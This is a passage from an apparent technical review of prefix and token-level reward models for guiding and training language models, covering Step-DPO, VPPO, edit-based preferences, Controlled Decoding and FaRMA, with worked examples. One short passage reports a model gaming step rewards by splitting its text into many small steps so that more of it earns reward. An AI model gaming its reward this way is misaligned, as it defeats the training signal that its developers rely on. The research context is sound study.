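and B is the same expression for the worse step. Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is its starting point, and β controls how far the two may drift apart. The shared steps appear only as context, so the loss never says that one sound beginning is better than another. A partial-sequence reward model could learn from the same pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, using the score of the shared prefix plus each step.

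Such pairs would suit reward-guided decoding, because a decoder also compares continuations of the same prefix. They would help less in deciding which of two drafts with different approaches to abandon, because the model is never trained on comparisons between unrelated beginnings.

Labeling complete solutions causes problems even when the two solutions share a beginning. *TPO* (2024) notes that responses with many steps in common have a smaller reward margin because those steps contribute equally to both, and it reweights steps to make the differences clearer. If both solutions continue for several steps after they diverge, the final answer also doesn't show which later step caused the failure. Step-DPO avoids this by ending both solutions at the step where they diverge.

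Someone still has to decide which next step is better, and any mistakes in that decision carry over into the pairs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that make this decision using stronger language models, process reward models or tree search. The experiments in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) build Step-DPO pairs with a process reward model whose labels are based on at least eight completions per step, which reintroduces rollout noise. Step-Controlled DPO instead generates errors from a chosen step onwards, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), so the location of the error is known in advance.

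*GPO* (2025) analyses pairs of next steps sampled from the starting model, where the preferred step has the higher advantage, meaning that it raises the expected reward more. The optimal policy for such pairs maximises the log-probability of each step weighted by exp(advantage/β). With β at 1, a step that raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points gets a weight of 1.65, and one that lowers it by the same amount gets 0.61. Focusing DPO on critical steps, as the paper proposes, improved all seven reported scores over standard DPO, by 1.05 to 6.67 points. The two largest gains were both from 20.00% to 26.67%, which would be only two more correct answers on a 30-question test.

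### Rewarding the sound opening of a wrong solution

*Save the Good Prefix* applies the first-error idea to reinforcement learning. Its method, VPPO, gives a correct solution a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, a process reward model finds the first error, and the steps before that error receive a smaller reward α, set to 0.5 in the experiments.

Suppose GRPO samples the two school-trip solutions and all steps have the same length. The rewards are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. Before rescaling, each of the winner's steps gets +0.5 and each of the loser's gets −0.5, including the three sound ones. Under VPPO, the loser's average reward is 0.5 × 3/5, or 0.3, so the mean of the two solutions is 0.65. The winner's steps get +0.35, the loser's sound steps get −0.15, and its last two steps get −0.65.

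The sound steps still receive a small penalty in this example. For more capable models, the paper recommends replacing such negative values with zero. If both sampled solutions had gone wrong at step 4, GRPO would have given no training signal, while VPPO would have given their sound steps +0.2 and the rest −0.3.

VPPO averaged 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO across eight mathematics benchmarks, depending on which of three base models was used. A method that mixed the average step score into the final reward did worse than GRPO with all three models. This suggests that a process reward model can be more useful for locating errors than for supplying rewards to maximise.

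A separate experiment on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 questions, tested whether sound openings are worth keeping. For eight questions, all 32 full attempts failed, but at least one continuation of a sound opening from those attempts succeeded. For one question, at least one full attempt succeeded, but every continuation failed. This comparison overstates the value of the openings because the model sampled 32 continuations from each one, up to 1,024 more attempts per question. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of extra attempts from scratch.

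The detector must also be reliable. On the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, it found the exact first error in 63.2% of cases, placed it too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found no error in the remaining 4.5%. The paper counts only late detections as harmful, since they reward a wrong step. Early detections are safer, but they leave some sound steps unrewarded.

Step boundaries that the model writes itself are also an unreliable basis for a reward, because rewarding steps gives the model an incentive to change how it divides its text. When VPPO rewarded the entire sound opening, the model began splitting its work into many small steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error. Withholding the reward from the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the prompt, greatly reduced this. In *ExpRL* (2026), training with prefix rewards had the opposite effect.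 About 98.3% of the base model's responses contained at least one heading that marked a step, but after training with a length limit, many had only one or none. A similar run with a different model and no length limit did not show this decline.

### Solutions that correct themselves

Stopping the labels at the first error means treating everything after it as useless, but a model may go back and correct its mistake. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, point out that sound and unsound steps often alternate in long reasoning. They distinguish error propagation, in which later steps build on a mistake, from error cessation, in which later steps no longer do. They used a language model to label 1.7 million samples with this distinction and trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on them.

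*The Weakest Link Tells It All* handles backtracking by treating a solution as a graph that links each statement to the statements it depends on. An error remains in the graph as long as later steps only add statements. If later steps delete or change the faulty statement, the graph can become sound again, so a later prefix may deserve a better label than an earlier one.

Rollout labels can also miss a mistake when the model later corrects itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes a solution that claimed 481 was prime, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on ordinary rollout labels gave the claim a high score, whereas those trained with an adjustment for self-correction penalised it sharply.

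ProcessBench can't show how common this is in current reasoning models, because its solutions come from instruction-tuned models released by 2024. The choice of label matters more for models that backtrack a lot. Suppose step 2 of a solution to the school-trip problem has £350 instead of £360, and completions from there reach the right answer 54% of the time. A human annotator would label the step wrong. The soft rollout label would be about 0.54, and a hard label from eight completions would almost certainly be "sound". The human label is useful for checking a proof, but deciding whether to continue a draft during decoding requires the 0.54 estimate.

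## Learning prefix preferences from edits

Step-DPO requires someone to build preference pairs that share a beginning and diverge at one step. Editors produce such pairs whenever they correct a draft, with the original text as the loser and the corrected text as the winner. The two texts are identical up to the first change, which shows where the editor saw a difference in quality. An ordinary preference pair doesn't show this.

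Most edit data comes from translation, where people routinely correct machine output before publication, a job called post-editing. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that an annotator normally chooses between two finished texts, whereas a post-editor starts with one and writes the other to improve on it. They expect post-edits to give more reliable preferences, because earlier research found that annotators agreed less when ranking pairs of translations than when rating them on a five-point scale.

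### A one-word correction

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) gives an example in which a system translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". "Dicker" means thick in the sense of fat, and a dense forest is "ein dichter Wald", so the smallest correction replaces one word. The table treats each word as one token.

| Cut | Original (loser) | Corrected (winner) | Effect on training |
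|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Es | Es | none |
| 2 | Es war | Es war | none |
| 3 | Es war ein | Es war ein | none |
| 4 | Es war ein dicker | Es war ein dichter | raises "dichter" above "dicker" |
| 5 | Es war ein dicker Wald | Es war ein dichter Wald | keeps the mistake in the score |

The first three cuts give identical prefixes, so they have no effect. The fourth compares the two words a decoder would choose between after "Es war ein". The label at the fifth cut is also correct, because the original still contains the mistake. So when an edit replaces one wrong word with a right one, label inheritance produces no false labels.

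The same holds for the school-trip problem. A minimal correction of the wrong solution leaves its three correct steps unchanged, so training never penalizes them. The correction changes "12" to "10" in both of the last two steps, although the second change is needed only because of the first.

When two texts share a long beginning and differ in only a few words, training concentrates the whole difference in their scores on those words, a side effect that Berger and colleagues raise as a question for future work. They fine-tune with IPO, a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap of 1/(2β) between the two texts' changes in log-probability. With their β of 0.1, the gap is 5. If 20 words differ, each contributes 0.25 on average, but if only the last word differs, it must account for the full gap, which multiplies its odds against the original word by about 148. The Bradley-Terry loss sets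 no fixed gap but has the same side effect, so one mistaken edit can badly distort the scores of the changed words.

### Insertions, deletions and alignment

Inserting a word, unlike replacing one, shifts every later word in the edited text by one position. For example, the system might translate "It was a very thick forest" without "very", and the editor would then add "sehr".

| Position | Original | Corrected |
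|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Es war ein | Es war ein |
| 4 | dichter | sehr |
| 5 | Wald | dichter |
| 6 | (end) | Wald |
| 7 | (padding) | (end) |

The editor added only "sehr", but the two translations now differ at every position from the fourth onwards. Cutting both after the fourth word still gives a useful pair, since a decoder should prefer "sehr" to "dichter" there. Cutting after the fifth pairs "Es war ein dichter Wald" with "Es war ein sehr dichter". The label is defensible because the original translation omits a word, but the prefixes also differ in how much of the source they have translated, and a network can't tell from this pair which difference mattered. If most corrections in a dataset insert words, the preferred prefix will usually have covered less of the source, and the network may learn to favour such prefixes. In decoding, that would favour wordy phrasing. Corrections that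 mostly delete words would have the opposite effect.

The repair is to align the texts before cutting them. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the correction. Then

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ],

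where c is 0 if the i-th and j-th words match and 1 if they don't. The three options delete a word, insert one, or keep or replace one. A program fills in the table from D(0, 0) = 0 and then traces the cheapest path back from the last cell to see which words correspond. In this example the distance is 1, and the path pairs "dichter" with "dichter" and "Wald" with "Wald".

Training can then compare "Es war ein dichter" with "Es war ein sehr dichter". These prefixes have four and five words, so the prefix loss must handle unequal lengths. The alignment also pairs "Es war ein" with "Es war ein sehr", but training should skip this pair because the shorter prefix contains no error, since "sehr" could still come next. A workable rule is to compare the two next words directly at the first change, where the preceding text is still identical, and to cut both texts at corresponding words after that.

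Alignment works less well when an editor rewrites a phrase. In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, the post-editor changed "Es war ein dicker Wald" to "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald". The edit distance is 5, with three words replaced and two inserted. But the three old words can pair with any three of the five new ones in order, so ten alignments have this distance, and four of them don't match "dicker" with "dichten". Counting substitutions between similarly spelled words as smaller edits could break the tie.

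Heavy editing is common. In the German test data that Berger and colleagues used, turning the machine translations into the post-edits took about 36 edits per 100 words. If edits fell at random, the first would come around the third word, so the two versions would share only about two words at the start.

### Unchanged errors and unnecessary changes

An editor may leave a word unchanged without approving it. In one sentence that Kreutzer and colleagues examined, the translation had changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the mistake remained after correction. They call this the "telephone game" effect, in which editors miss errors that don't disturb the flow of a sentence when something more obvious needs fixing.

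Prefix comparisons still work reasonably well here, because an error in both texts doesn't determine which one is preferred. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce the corrected text, would make "Caboano" more likely. Berger and colleagues found that fine-tuning also made the uncorrected translations more likely, although they weren't in the training data, presumably because the two versions are so similar.

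Editors also change text that needs no change. Kreutzer and colleagues give an example of over-editing that involves "Es handelte sich um" and "Es war", where the first is no better than the second. In their study, people left 26.2% of sentences unmarked when asked only to mark wrong words, but left only 0.29% unedited when asked to make corrections. They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked. Some of the extra edits were needed, since marking can't show a missing word or wrong word order.

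Over-editing moves the first change earlier in the text. The pair "Es war" and "Es handelte" then gets a label that reflects only taste, two words before the real mistake. Such labels cancel out over many comparisons if editors have different tastes, but if they all follow the same habit, the reward model learns it. That may be a fault for some purposes, but a company with a house style may want it.

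### Correcting compared with marking

The study by Kreutzer and colleagues also measured how much time and effort each kind of annotation takes. Ten people, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, annotated German translations of TED talks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors and needed 42 more clicks and keystrokes. The researchers then fine-tuned the translation system on the annotations.

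| Training signal | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.9 |
| All corrections (1,035 sentences) | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 |
| Markings (1,042 sentences) | 24.6 |
| Random markings | 24.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from corrections | 24.6 |
| One weight per sentence, from markings | 24.5 |

A fifth of the corrections takes about as much effort as all the markings, so once annotators had spent about five and a half hours in total, markings gave more improvement for the same effort. The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that edits help because they show where the error is. Giving every word in a sentence the same weight, based on how much of the sentence people had changed, worked as well or nearly as well as using the exact locations. But all the gains are below one BLEU point, so there is little room for the methods to differ.

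Annotators also agree less on markings than on corrections. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement on the share of wrong words in each sentence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for markings. A marking doesn't supply a better word either, so it gives a negative label for "dicker" but no preferred word to compare it with.

### The PARGS translation experiment

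Rashid and colleagues trained a PARGS reward model on these corrections and used it to guide English-to-German translation on IWSLT-2017, the collection of TED talks from which Kreutzer and colleagues took their sentences. They used Gemma-2b, a small language model, as both the base model and the reward model. All three methods always took the top-scoring token.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding without guidance | 31.7 ± 3.6 |
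| ARGS | 29.4 ± 3.4 |
| PARGS | 33.2 ± 3.5 |

The methods rank in the order the theory predicts, but the differences are small next to the reported errors, which the paper doesn't define. If these are standard errors of independent samples, PARGS's lead over greedy decoding is 0.3 standard errors and its lead over ARGS is 0.8. A test comparing the methods sentence by sentence could be much more sensitive, since some sentences are hard for every method. Rashid and colleagues report such tests for their other three tasks but not this one.

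Several features of the set-up probably hurt PARGS's performance. The published training set has only about a thousand corrections. Each draft and its correction are cut at the same position and padded without being aligned, so any insertion or deletion misaligns the later comparisons. The drafts came from an older, smaller translation network, whose mistakes may differ from those of Gemma-2b. A larger trial with aligned cuts would be a fairer test of what edits can contribute.

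### Labels for single tokens

A model can learn directly which words an editor removed and which the editor added, instead of comparing prefixes. *TLCR* (2024) describes a way to do this with edits by GPT-4 rather than humans, using the dialogue pairs in HH-RLHF.

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and both responses, and rewrites the rejected response with as few changes as possible so that it better matches human preferences.
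2. Edit distance aligns the rejected response with the rewritten one.
3. Tokens that GPT-4 deleted or replaced get the label 0, and tokens that it added get 1.
4. Unchanged tokens get 0.5.
5. A model learns to predict the label of each token from the text up to and including that token.

If the prediction is D, the token's reward is 2D − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. For an unchanged token, the loss is lowest at D = 0.5, where the reward is zero, so the method treats unchanged text as neutral rather than approved. In the forest example, the one-word correction gives "dicker" a negative label, "dichter" a positive one and the rest a neutral one. The human rewrite would also make "war" and "ein" negative, which shows why the instruction to change as little as possible matters.

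The reward depends only on text up to the current token, so a decoder could use it to choose between candidates, but *TLCR* uses it in reinforcement learning, with Llama-2-7B as the language model. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten, this method scored 5.04, compared with 4.68 for PPO with an ordinary reward model. When the ordinary reward model learned from the GPT-4 edits as whole comparisons, the score was only 4.21. The edits therefore helped only when training used their location, contrary to what Kreutzer and colleagues found for translation. The scores are averages over three runs without margins of error, and GPT-4 both wrote the edits and judged the answers. Human raters offer some independent support. Given responses from four systems, they chose the response from the system trained with token rewards 45% of the time, where chance would be 25%.

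Adding up token rewards gives a prefix a score that depends on its length, so the score can't fairly rank drafts of different lengths. *TLCR* reports that removing the negative rewards led the language model to write longer responses, because these collected more positive rewards, and that removing the positive rewards led it to write shorter ones.

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024) applies the idea to reasoning. It trains a reward model to rewrite wrong solutions with as few edits as possible, then uses that model to score the quality of each token. The constraint is important in mathematics because a correct solution written without it may use a different method and share almost no words with the wrong one. The *TLCR* paper, which presents a competing method, criticises the approach for needing strong regularisation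 to compensate for a weak reward model.

### Post-edits and user edits as whole preferences

Most other research feeds the complete original and the complete correction into a preference loss. Berger and colleagues did this with the translation model Tower-Base, using 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian examples. The editor had changed nothing in 56.7% of the Russian examples, so those contain no preference. Before training, the model gave the corrected text a higher average token probability than the original in 57.8% of edited German test pairs. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 61.7%, and adding IPO afterwards raised it to 69.9%. Translation quality improved only slightly, with one automatic score rising from 95.63 after supervised fine-tuning to 95.87 after IPO. Even the best model still ranked the original higher in about 30% of pairs, which suggests that many edits are hard to predict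 from other edits.

Users of writing and coding assistants also edit drafts without being paid to. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) treats each edit as three signals. The edited text is an example to imitate, it is preferable to the original, and the edit distance is a penalty to reduce. The paper notes that when a user improves a draft only partly, imitation trains the model on mediocre text, but the preference is still valid.

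They also give a condition under which such preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Let c(y) be the average amount of editing that users would do to a response y. The ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(−c(y)/β). The condition is that users turn y into y′ more often than y′ into y in the same ratio as the ideal policy prefers y′ to y. A pair can arise because the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the other way round. When the two cases are weighed against each other, the base model's probabilities cancel, and the probability that y′ is the edited version is

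σ((c(y) − c(y′)) / β).

When β is 2, a draft that would need six edits has a σ(2), or 88%, chance of losing to one that would need two. The condition requires that users sometimes make a text worse, and in exactly the right proportion, so it is an idealisation, much like the Bradley-Terry model. It also applies only to complete texts, so a prefix would still have to inherit its label. In experiments with simulated users, combining the three signals worked better than using any one alone.

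Edits also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used 24,220 Hindi post-edits of an older translation system's output to try to improve a newer system. The post-edits were closer to the old system's wording than to the new one's in 55% of cases, and closer to the new one's in 24%. They followed the house style better than the new model's translations but were worse in most other respects. DPO on these pairs made no clear difference to the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks (−0.4 points, with a margin of 1.3).

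Their own method lowers the probability of both texts, the original more than the edit, while keeping the model close to its own translations. It raised the share by 14.9 points, and professional translators found a gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. However, the automatic accuracy score fell by 5.4 points because the model sometimes simplified too much. A prefix reward model would face a related problem, since the old edits can show that one phrase is better than another but don't compare either with the phrase the current base model would choose.

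### Edits by people and by language models

Language models write edits cheaply and can follow an instruction to change as little as possible, which keeps the shared prefixes long and makes the two versions easy to align. They are weaker at finding errors. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), a pilot study on technical terms, found that a model asked to correct its own translations treated them as already correct and did not follow the instruction. GPT-4 had an easier task in *TLCR* because it revised another model's response and was given the response that people had preferred.

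People notice errors that a model overlooks, but they work slowly and rewrite more than they need to. Dividing the work may combine the strengths of both. People would mark the wrong words, which takes about a fifth as long as correcting them, and a model would supply the replacements. When the pilot study added human markings to the prompt, the model made twice as many edits to the marked words, and human evaluators judged nearly 70% of its edits correct. Someone would still have to filter out the incorrect edits before using the pairs, because a wrong replacement would put a bad word in the preferred text where the training signal is strongest.

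## Training targets that do not label prefixes by the final comparison

Inherited labels, whether from ordinary comparisons or from edits, give each prefix the label its finished text received when compared with another. A developer can instead define what a prefix score should mean and train a model to output that score. The possible definitions differ mainly in what they assume about the rest of the response.

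Suppose prefix A leads equally often to an ending with a reward of 6 and one with a reward of −6. For example, A could be "Cover it with a" if the base model is equally likely to continue with "metal lid" or "glass of water". Prefix B always leads to a reward of 4.

| Target | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| Best continuation | 6 | 4 | 88% |
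| Value under KL-regularised training | 5.31 | 4 | 79% |
| Inherited labels | 0.24 below B | – | 44% |

The scores for the first two targets come from the FaRMA paper by Rashid and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the formulas. The last column assumes that the base model gives both beginnings equal probability and that β is 1. The row for inherited labels also assumes that A's endings are as frequent in the preference data as under the base model, and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The ending worth 6 then beats B's in 88% of comparisons and the ending worth −6 almost never does, so A wins 44% of the time.

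### The expected reward under the base model

Controlled Decoding, which Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) present in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, defines the value of a prefix as the average final reward when the base model writes the rest:

V(y_1:i) = E[r(y)], with all tokens after y_i sampled from π_ref.

The rewards come from a full-sequence reward model, so preference pairs matter only through that model. The paper gives two ways to train V.

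CD-FUDGE, named after an earlier decoding method, samples complete responses from the base model and uses each response's reward as the target for all its prefixes. The loss is

½ Σ_i (V(y_1:i) − r(y))².

A squared loss is lowest at the mean of its targets. Half of the sampled responses that begin with A have a target of 6 and half have −6, so the best score for A is 0. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, gradient descent on this loss converges to a stationary point of the same loss with the true expected rewards as targets.

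CD-Q uses the model's own scores one token later as the target:

½ Σ_i (V(y_1:i) − Σ_z π_ref(z | y_1:i) · V(y_1:i, z))².

Here z runs over all possible next tokens. The target at the end-of-sequence token is r(y), and training treats every target as a constant, so information about the reward moves back through the response one token at a time. The target already includes the base model's probabilities, so the training responses need not come from the base model, but the base model must be available during training.

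The paper's Theorem 2.1 states that it is best to sample the next token z with probability proportional to π_ref(z) · exp(λV), where V is the value after adding z and λ plays the role of β. The theorem's objective weighs the gain from one guided token against the shift away from the base model, and assumes that the base model generates every later token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this is more restrictive than the RLHF objective. In actual decoding, the later tokens are guided too, so a decoder that starts with A would nearly always then choose the ending worth 6.

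The trained scorers were also less accurate than the reward model used to train them. On 1,500 pairs of complete HH-RLHF responses, the reward model picked the preferred response 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.9% for CD-FUDGE and 63.1% for CD-Q. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the gap. Using the scores to guide the choice of each token hardly improved helpfulness and harmlessness. Sampling several blocks of tokens and keeping the highest-scoring one helped substantially, though less than best-of-N.

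The method did better when the reward was the length of the response, which involves no noisy preferences. Choosing among six blocks at a time with CD-Q produced responses about as long as best-of-50 did, for the same shift from the base model. CD-FUDGE did much worse at choosing blocks, and its length predictions were noisier.

Reward-Augmented Decoding, described in the first section, also fits prefix scores to a final number. It uses texts with known scores and weights the squared error at position i by i, so that later prefixes count more. Its scores estimate the average outcome for the people or models that wrote those texts, which may differ from the average for the base model. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Rank Generation with Pairwise Partial Rewards*, arrange sampled texts in a tree, where texts with the same beginning share a branch. They train a model to rank the alternatives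 where branches split, which avoids estimating a number for each prefix.

### The reward of the best continuation

FaRMA scores a prefix by the best response that can still follow. Rashid and colleagues express this as a constraint between neighbouring positions:

V(y_1:i) = max over next tokens of V(y_1:i+1).

Applying the constraint repeatedly up to the end of the response gives the highest reward of any finished response that starts with the prefix. Training alternates between two losses:

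1. the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of finished responses
2. the squared difference ½ (V(y_1:i) − max V(y_1:i+1))², on prefixes cut from winning responses.

The second loss only aligns a prefix's score with that of its best next token, without using preferences. Because FaRMA scores every next token at once, finding the highest score takes a single pass. Training for the summary experiments ran for five rounds, each with 8,000 pairs and 8,000 prefixes.

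Theorem 2 of the paper uses prefixes A and B to show that Controlled Decoding can score a prefix of the best response lower than another prefix. Theorem 3 states that FaRMA can't do this, given unlimited training data and a sufficiently expressive model. If y* is the best response, each of its prefixes has the value r(y*), and no other prefix can lead to a higher reward. Ties occur only with prefixes that can also lead to an equally good response, so this result avoids the widespread ties that are a problem for strict score consistency.

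Taken literally, though, the target has a similar weakness, because a later correction can fix almost any bad beginning. "Pour water on it" could continue with "and the fire will spread, so use a lid instead". Over all possible texts, the best continuation of a bad beginning may be nearly as good as the best response, so good and bad beginnings would get similar scores. The A and B example avoids this because its base model gives every other continuation a probability of zero.

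A second problem is that taking the maximum favors overestimated values. The maximum covers the whole vocabulary, but few tokens follow a given prefix in the training data, so the network has to extrapolate values for the rest. If 50,000 tokens all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the largest estimate will be about 4.2 on average. Even with ten tokens, it will be about 1.5. The constraint copies this inflated value into the prefix's score, which can then inflate the target for the prefix one token shorter.

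There is no reason to expect all prefixes to be inflated equally, so the error may not cancel when the decoder compares them. In ordinary Q-learning, the reinforcement learning method that FaRMA's constraint resembles, a program eventually tries an overrated action and lowers the action's score after the poor result. FaRMA learns from a fixed dataset, so nothing corrects the score of a token that never appears in it. Taking the maximum over only the base model's most likely tokens would reduce the problem, but the target would then depend on the base model.

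### The value under KL-regularised training

RLHF raises the reward while limiting the shift from the base model, and this objective implies its own value for a prefix:

V(y_1:i) = (1/β) · log E[exp(β r(y))],

where the average is again over the base model's completions. For A at β = 1, the average of e⁶ and e⁻⁶ is 201.7, and its logarithm is 5.31. With this value as the prefix score, token-by-token decoding reproduces the exact RLHF policy, which PARGS only approximates.

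The formula also connects the other two targets. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the expected reward, and as β grows, it approaches the reward of the best continuation. In the example, B has the higher value when β is below about 0.34 and A has the higher value when β is above that. Each target implies a different relation between a prefix and its possible next tokens z:

| Target | V(y_1:i) equals |
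|---|---|
| Expected reward | Σ_z π_ref(z) · V(y_1:i, z) |
| Best continuation | max_z V(y_1:i, z) |
| KL-regularised value | (1/β) · log Σ_z π_ref(z) · exp(β V(y_1:i, z)) |

A language model fine-tuned with DPO can supply the KL-regularised value without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show this in *From r to Q*. At the optimum with β = 1, the ratio log(π_DPO / π_ref) for a token equals the change in V that the token causes, where π_DPO denotes the fine-tuned model's probabilities. Adding up the ratios along a prefix therefore gives V(prefix) − V(prompt). (For other settings, DPO's own β is the inverse of the reward weight used here.)

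In the example, the best policy raises the probability of A from 50% to 79%, a log ratio of 0.45, and lowers the probability of B from 50% to 21%, a log ratio of −0.85. The two log ratios differ by 1.31, which is also the difference between 5.31 and 4.

Theorem 1 of the PARGS paper doesn't rule this out, even though DPO trains only on pairs of finished responses. The theorem relies on being able to move reward between tokens without changing the total. A language model has less freedom to do this because its next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so the probabilities of all finished responses determine the probability of every prefix. But a preference dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the trained network still has to generalise to the rest.

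The evidence that DPO's token rewards can locate errors is thin. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token rewards of a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. They describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

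They also tested beam search, which should work if the model's probabilities contain the values. Keeping five drafts raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, but keeping more than five produced very long summaries and lower win rates.

### Should a prefix score depend on the base model?

Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the base model's behavior, because RLHF is meant to improve that model and the dependence can introduce a bias. In their view, only the full-sequence reward model's preferences should matter. The table supports part of this argument. It gives the average final reward when a decoder uses each target to choose between A and B, and either the base model or a guided decoder generates the rest.

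| Target for the first choice | Base model writes the rest | Guided decoder writes the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Best continuation | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| KL-regularised value | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Inherited labels | 2.2 | 4.9 |

The expected reward is too low for A if guidance continues to the end, and the best continuation's reward is far too high if guidance stops after the first choice. Dropping weak drafts usually belongs in the first column, because the base model completes the remaining drafts. Token-level guidance is closer to the second column, but only if it is reliable.

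A is better than B on average only if the decoder has a more than 83% chance of reaching the ending worth 6. If it has to make several correct choices in a row to get there, and gets each one right with a probability of 95%, its chance is 86% with three choices and 81% with four. With four choices, B is the better start, yet the best-continuation target still gives A a score of 6.

The decoder may also be unable to reach the best ending, because it usually considers only the base model's k most likely tokens. If "metal" isn't among them after "Cover it with a", guidance can't select it.

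Independence from the base model also conflicts with the RLHF objective, whose exact prefix value is an average over the base model's completions. At β = 1, A has a higher value than B only if the base model writes the good ending at least 13.5% of the time. Below that rate, the extra reward doesn't make up for the penalty for shifting away from the base model. Someone who wants only the highest reward can ignore this, but reward models make mistakes, and the penalty is meant to limit the damage.

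Dependence on one base model may matter little in practice. Mudgal and colleagues trained their scores with the smallest PaLM 2 model and used them, without retraining, to guide two larger ones. Choosing blocks with these scores did about as well as best-of-N for length and for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores also worked with a version of the small model already fine-tuned with DPO. These models are all closely related, so the results are weak evidence about base models from other developers.

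None of these targets exactly describes the most relevant continuation, which is the one the guided decoder will write. A developer could train CD-FUDGE on responses from the guided decoder instead of the base model, and repeat this as the scores improve. For ordinary token-level guidance, the KL-regularised value seems the best default, because it accounts for later guidance and still gives less weight to endings that the base model is unlikely to write.

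### FaRMA's results

Rashid and colleagues tested FaRMA in the same summary and dialogue experiments in which PARGS had no clear lead over ARGS. A separate full-sequence reward model scored 100 summaries and 50 dialogue responses for each method. The table gives average rewards with standard errors.

| Method | TL;DR summaries | HH dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 1.18 ± 0.12 |
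| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 1.24 ± 0.13 |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 1.63 ± 0.17 |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 1.92 ± 0.19 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 1.80 ± 0.18 |
| DPO | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 1.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 1.92 ± 0.22 |

On summaries, FaRMA matched DPO and PPO without fine-tuning the base model. It beat Controlled Decoding by 0.90 (about four standard errors) and PARGS by 0.49 (about two). On dialogue, it beat Controlled Decoding by about 2.5 standard errors, but its 0.17 lead over PARGS and its differences from CARDS, DPO and PPO were too small to distinguish from chance.

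The ranking is reversed in a third comparison, on UltraFeedback, where PARGS averaged −1.01 and FaRMA −1.20, with standard errors of 0.26 and 0.21. The paper's text lists FaRMA's reward as the best, which contradicts the paper's table, although this difference is also within the error.

Response length may explain part of the dialogue result. FaRMA's responses averaged about 90 tokens, compared with 77 for PARGS and 63 for Controlled Decoding, and many reward models score longer answers higher. Length can't explain the summarisation result, because FaRMA's summaries were the shortest of the three.

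These results support FaRMA as a complete method more than they support the best-continuation target. FaRMA also has a different output layer and training schedule. In addition, the comparison uses Controlled Decoding for token-level guidance, a setting in which Mudgal and colleagues found it weak on dialogue. A cleaner test would keep FaRMA's network and replace only the maximum with the base model's average or with the KL-regularised formula.

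Results from the smaller FaRMA models suggest that most of the benefit doesn't require a large reward model. On dialogue, versions with 1 billion and 400 million parameters averaged 1.56 and 1.49, compared with 1.18 for the unguided base model. There was no sign that aiming for the best continuation made all responses alike. On the overlap measure that the PARGS paper used, FaRMA scored 0.24 on dialogue, compared with 0.29 for the base model and 0.33 for both PARGS and Controlled Decoding.

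### Sums of token scores

A reward model can also learn a score for every token from finished pairs alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the basic version in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*. If s_t is the score of token t, the loss is

−log σ(Σ_t s_t(winner) − Σ_t s_t(loser)).

By Theorem 1, this loss alone doesn't determine the sum up to any earlier token, so any meaning the prefix sums have must come from how the network generalises.

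Adding up token scores also favours long texts. Yang and colleagues restrict each score to between 0 and 1, so ten tokens at 0.5 total 5, while six better tokens at 0.8 total 4.8. As alternatives to the sum, they offer the average and smooth versions of the maximum and minimum. The maximum suits tasks such as writing a short prompt for a text classifier, where a single key token can be more effective than several mediocre ones.

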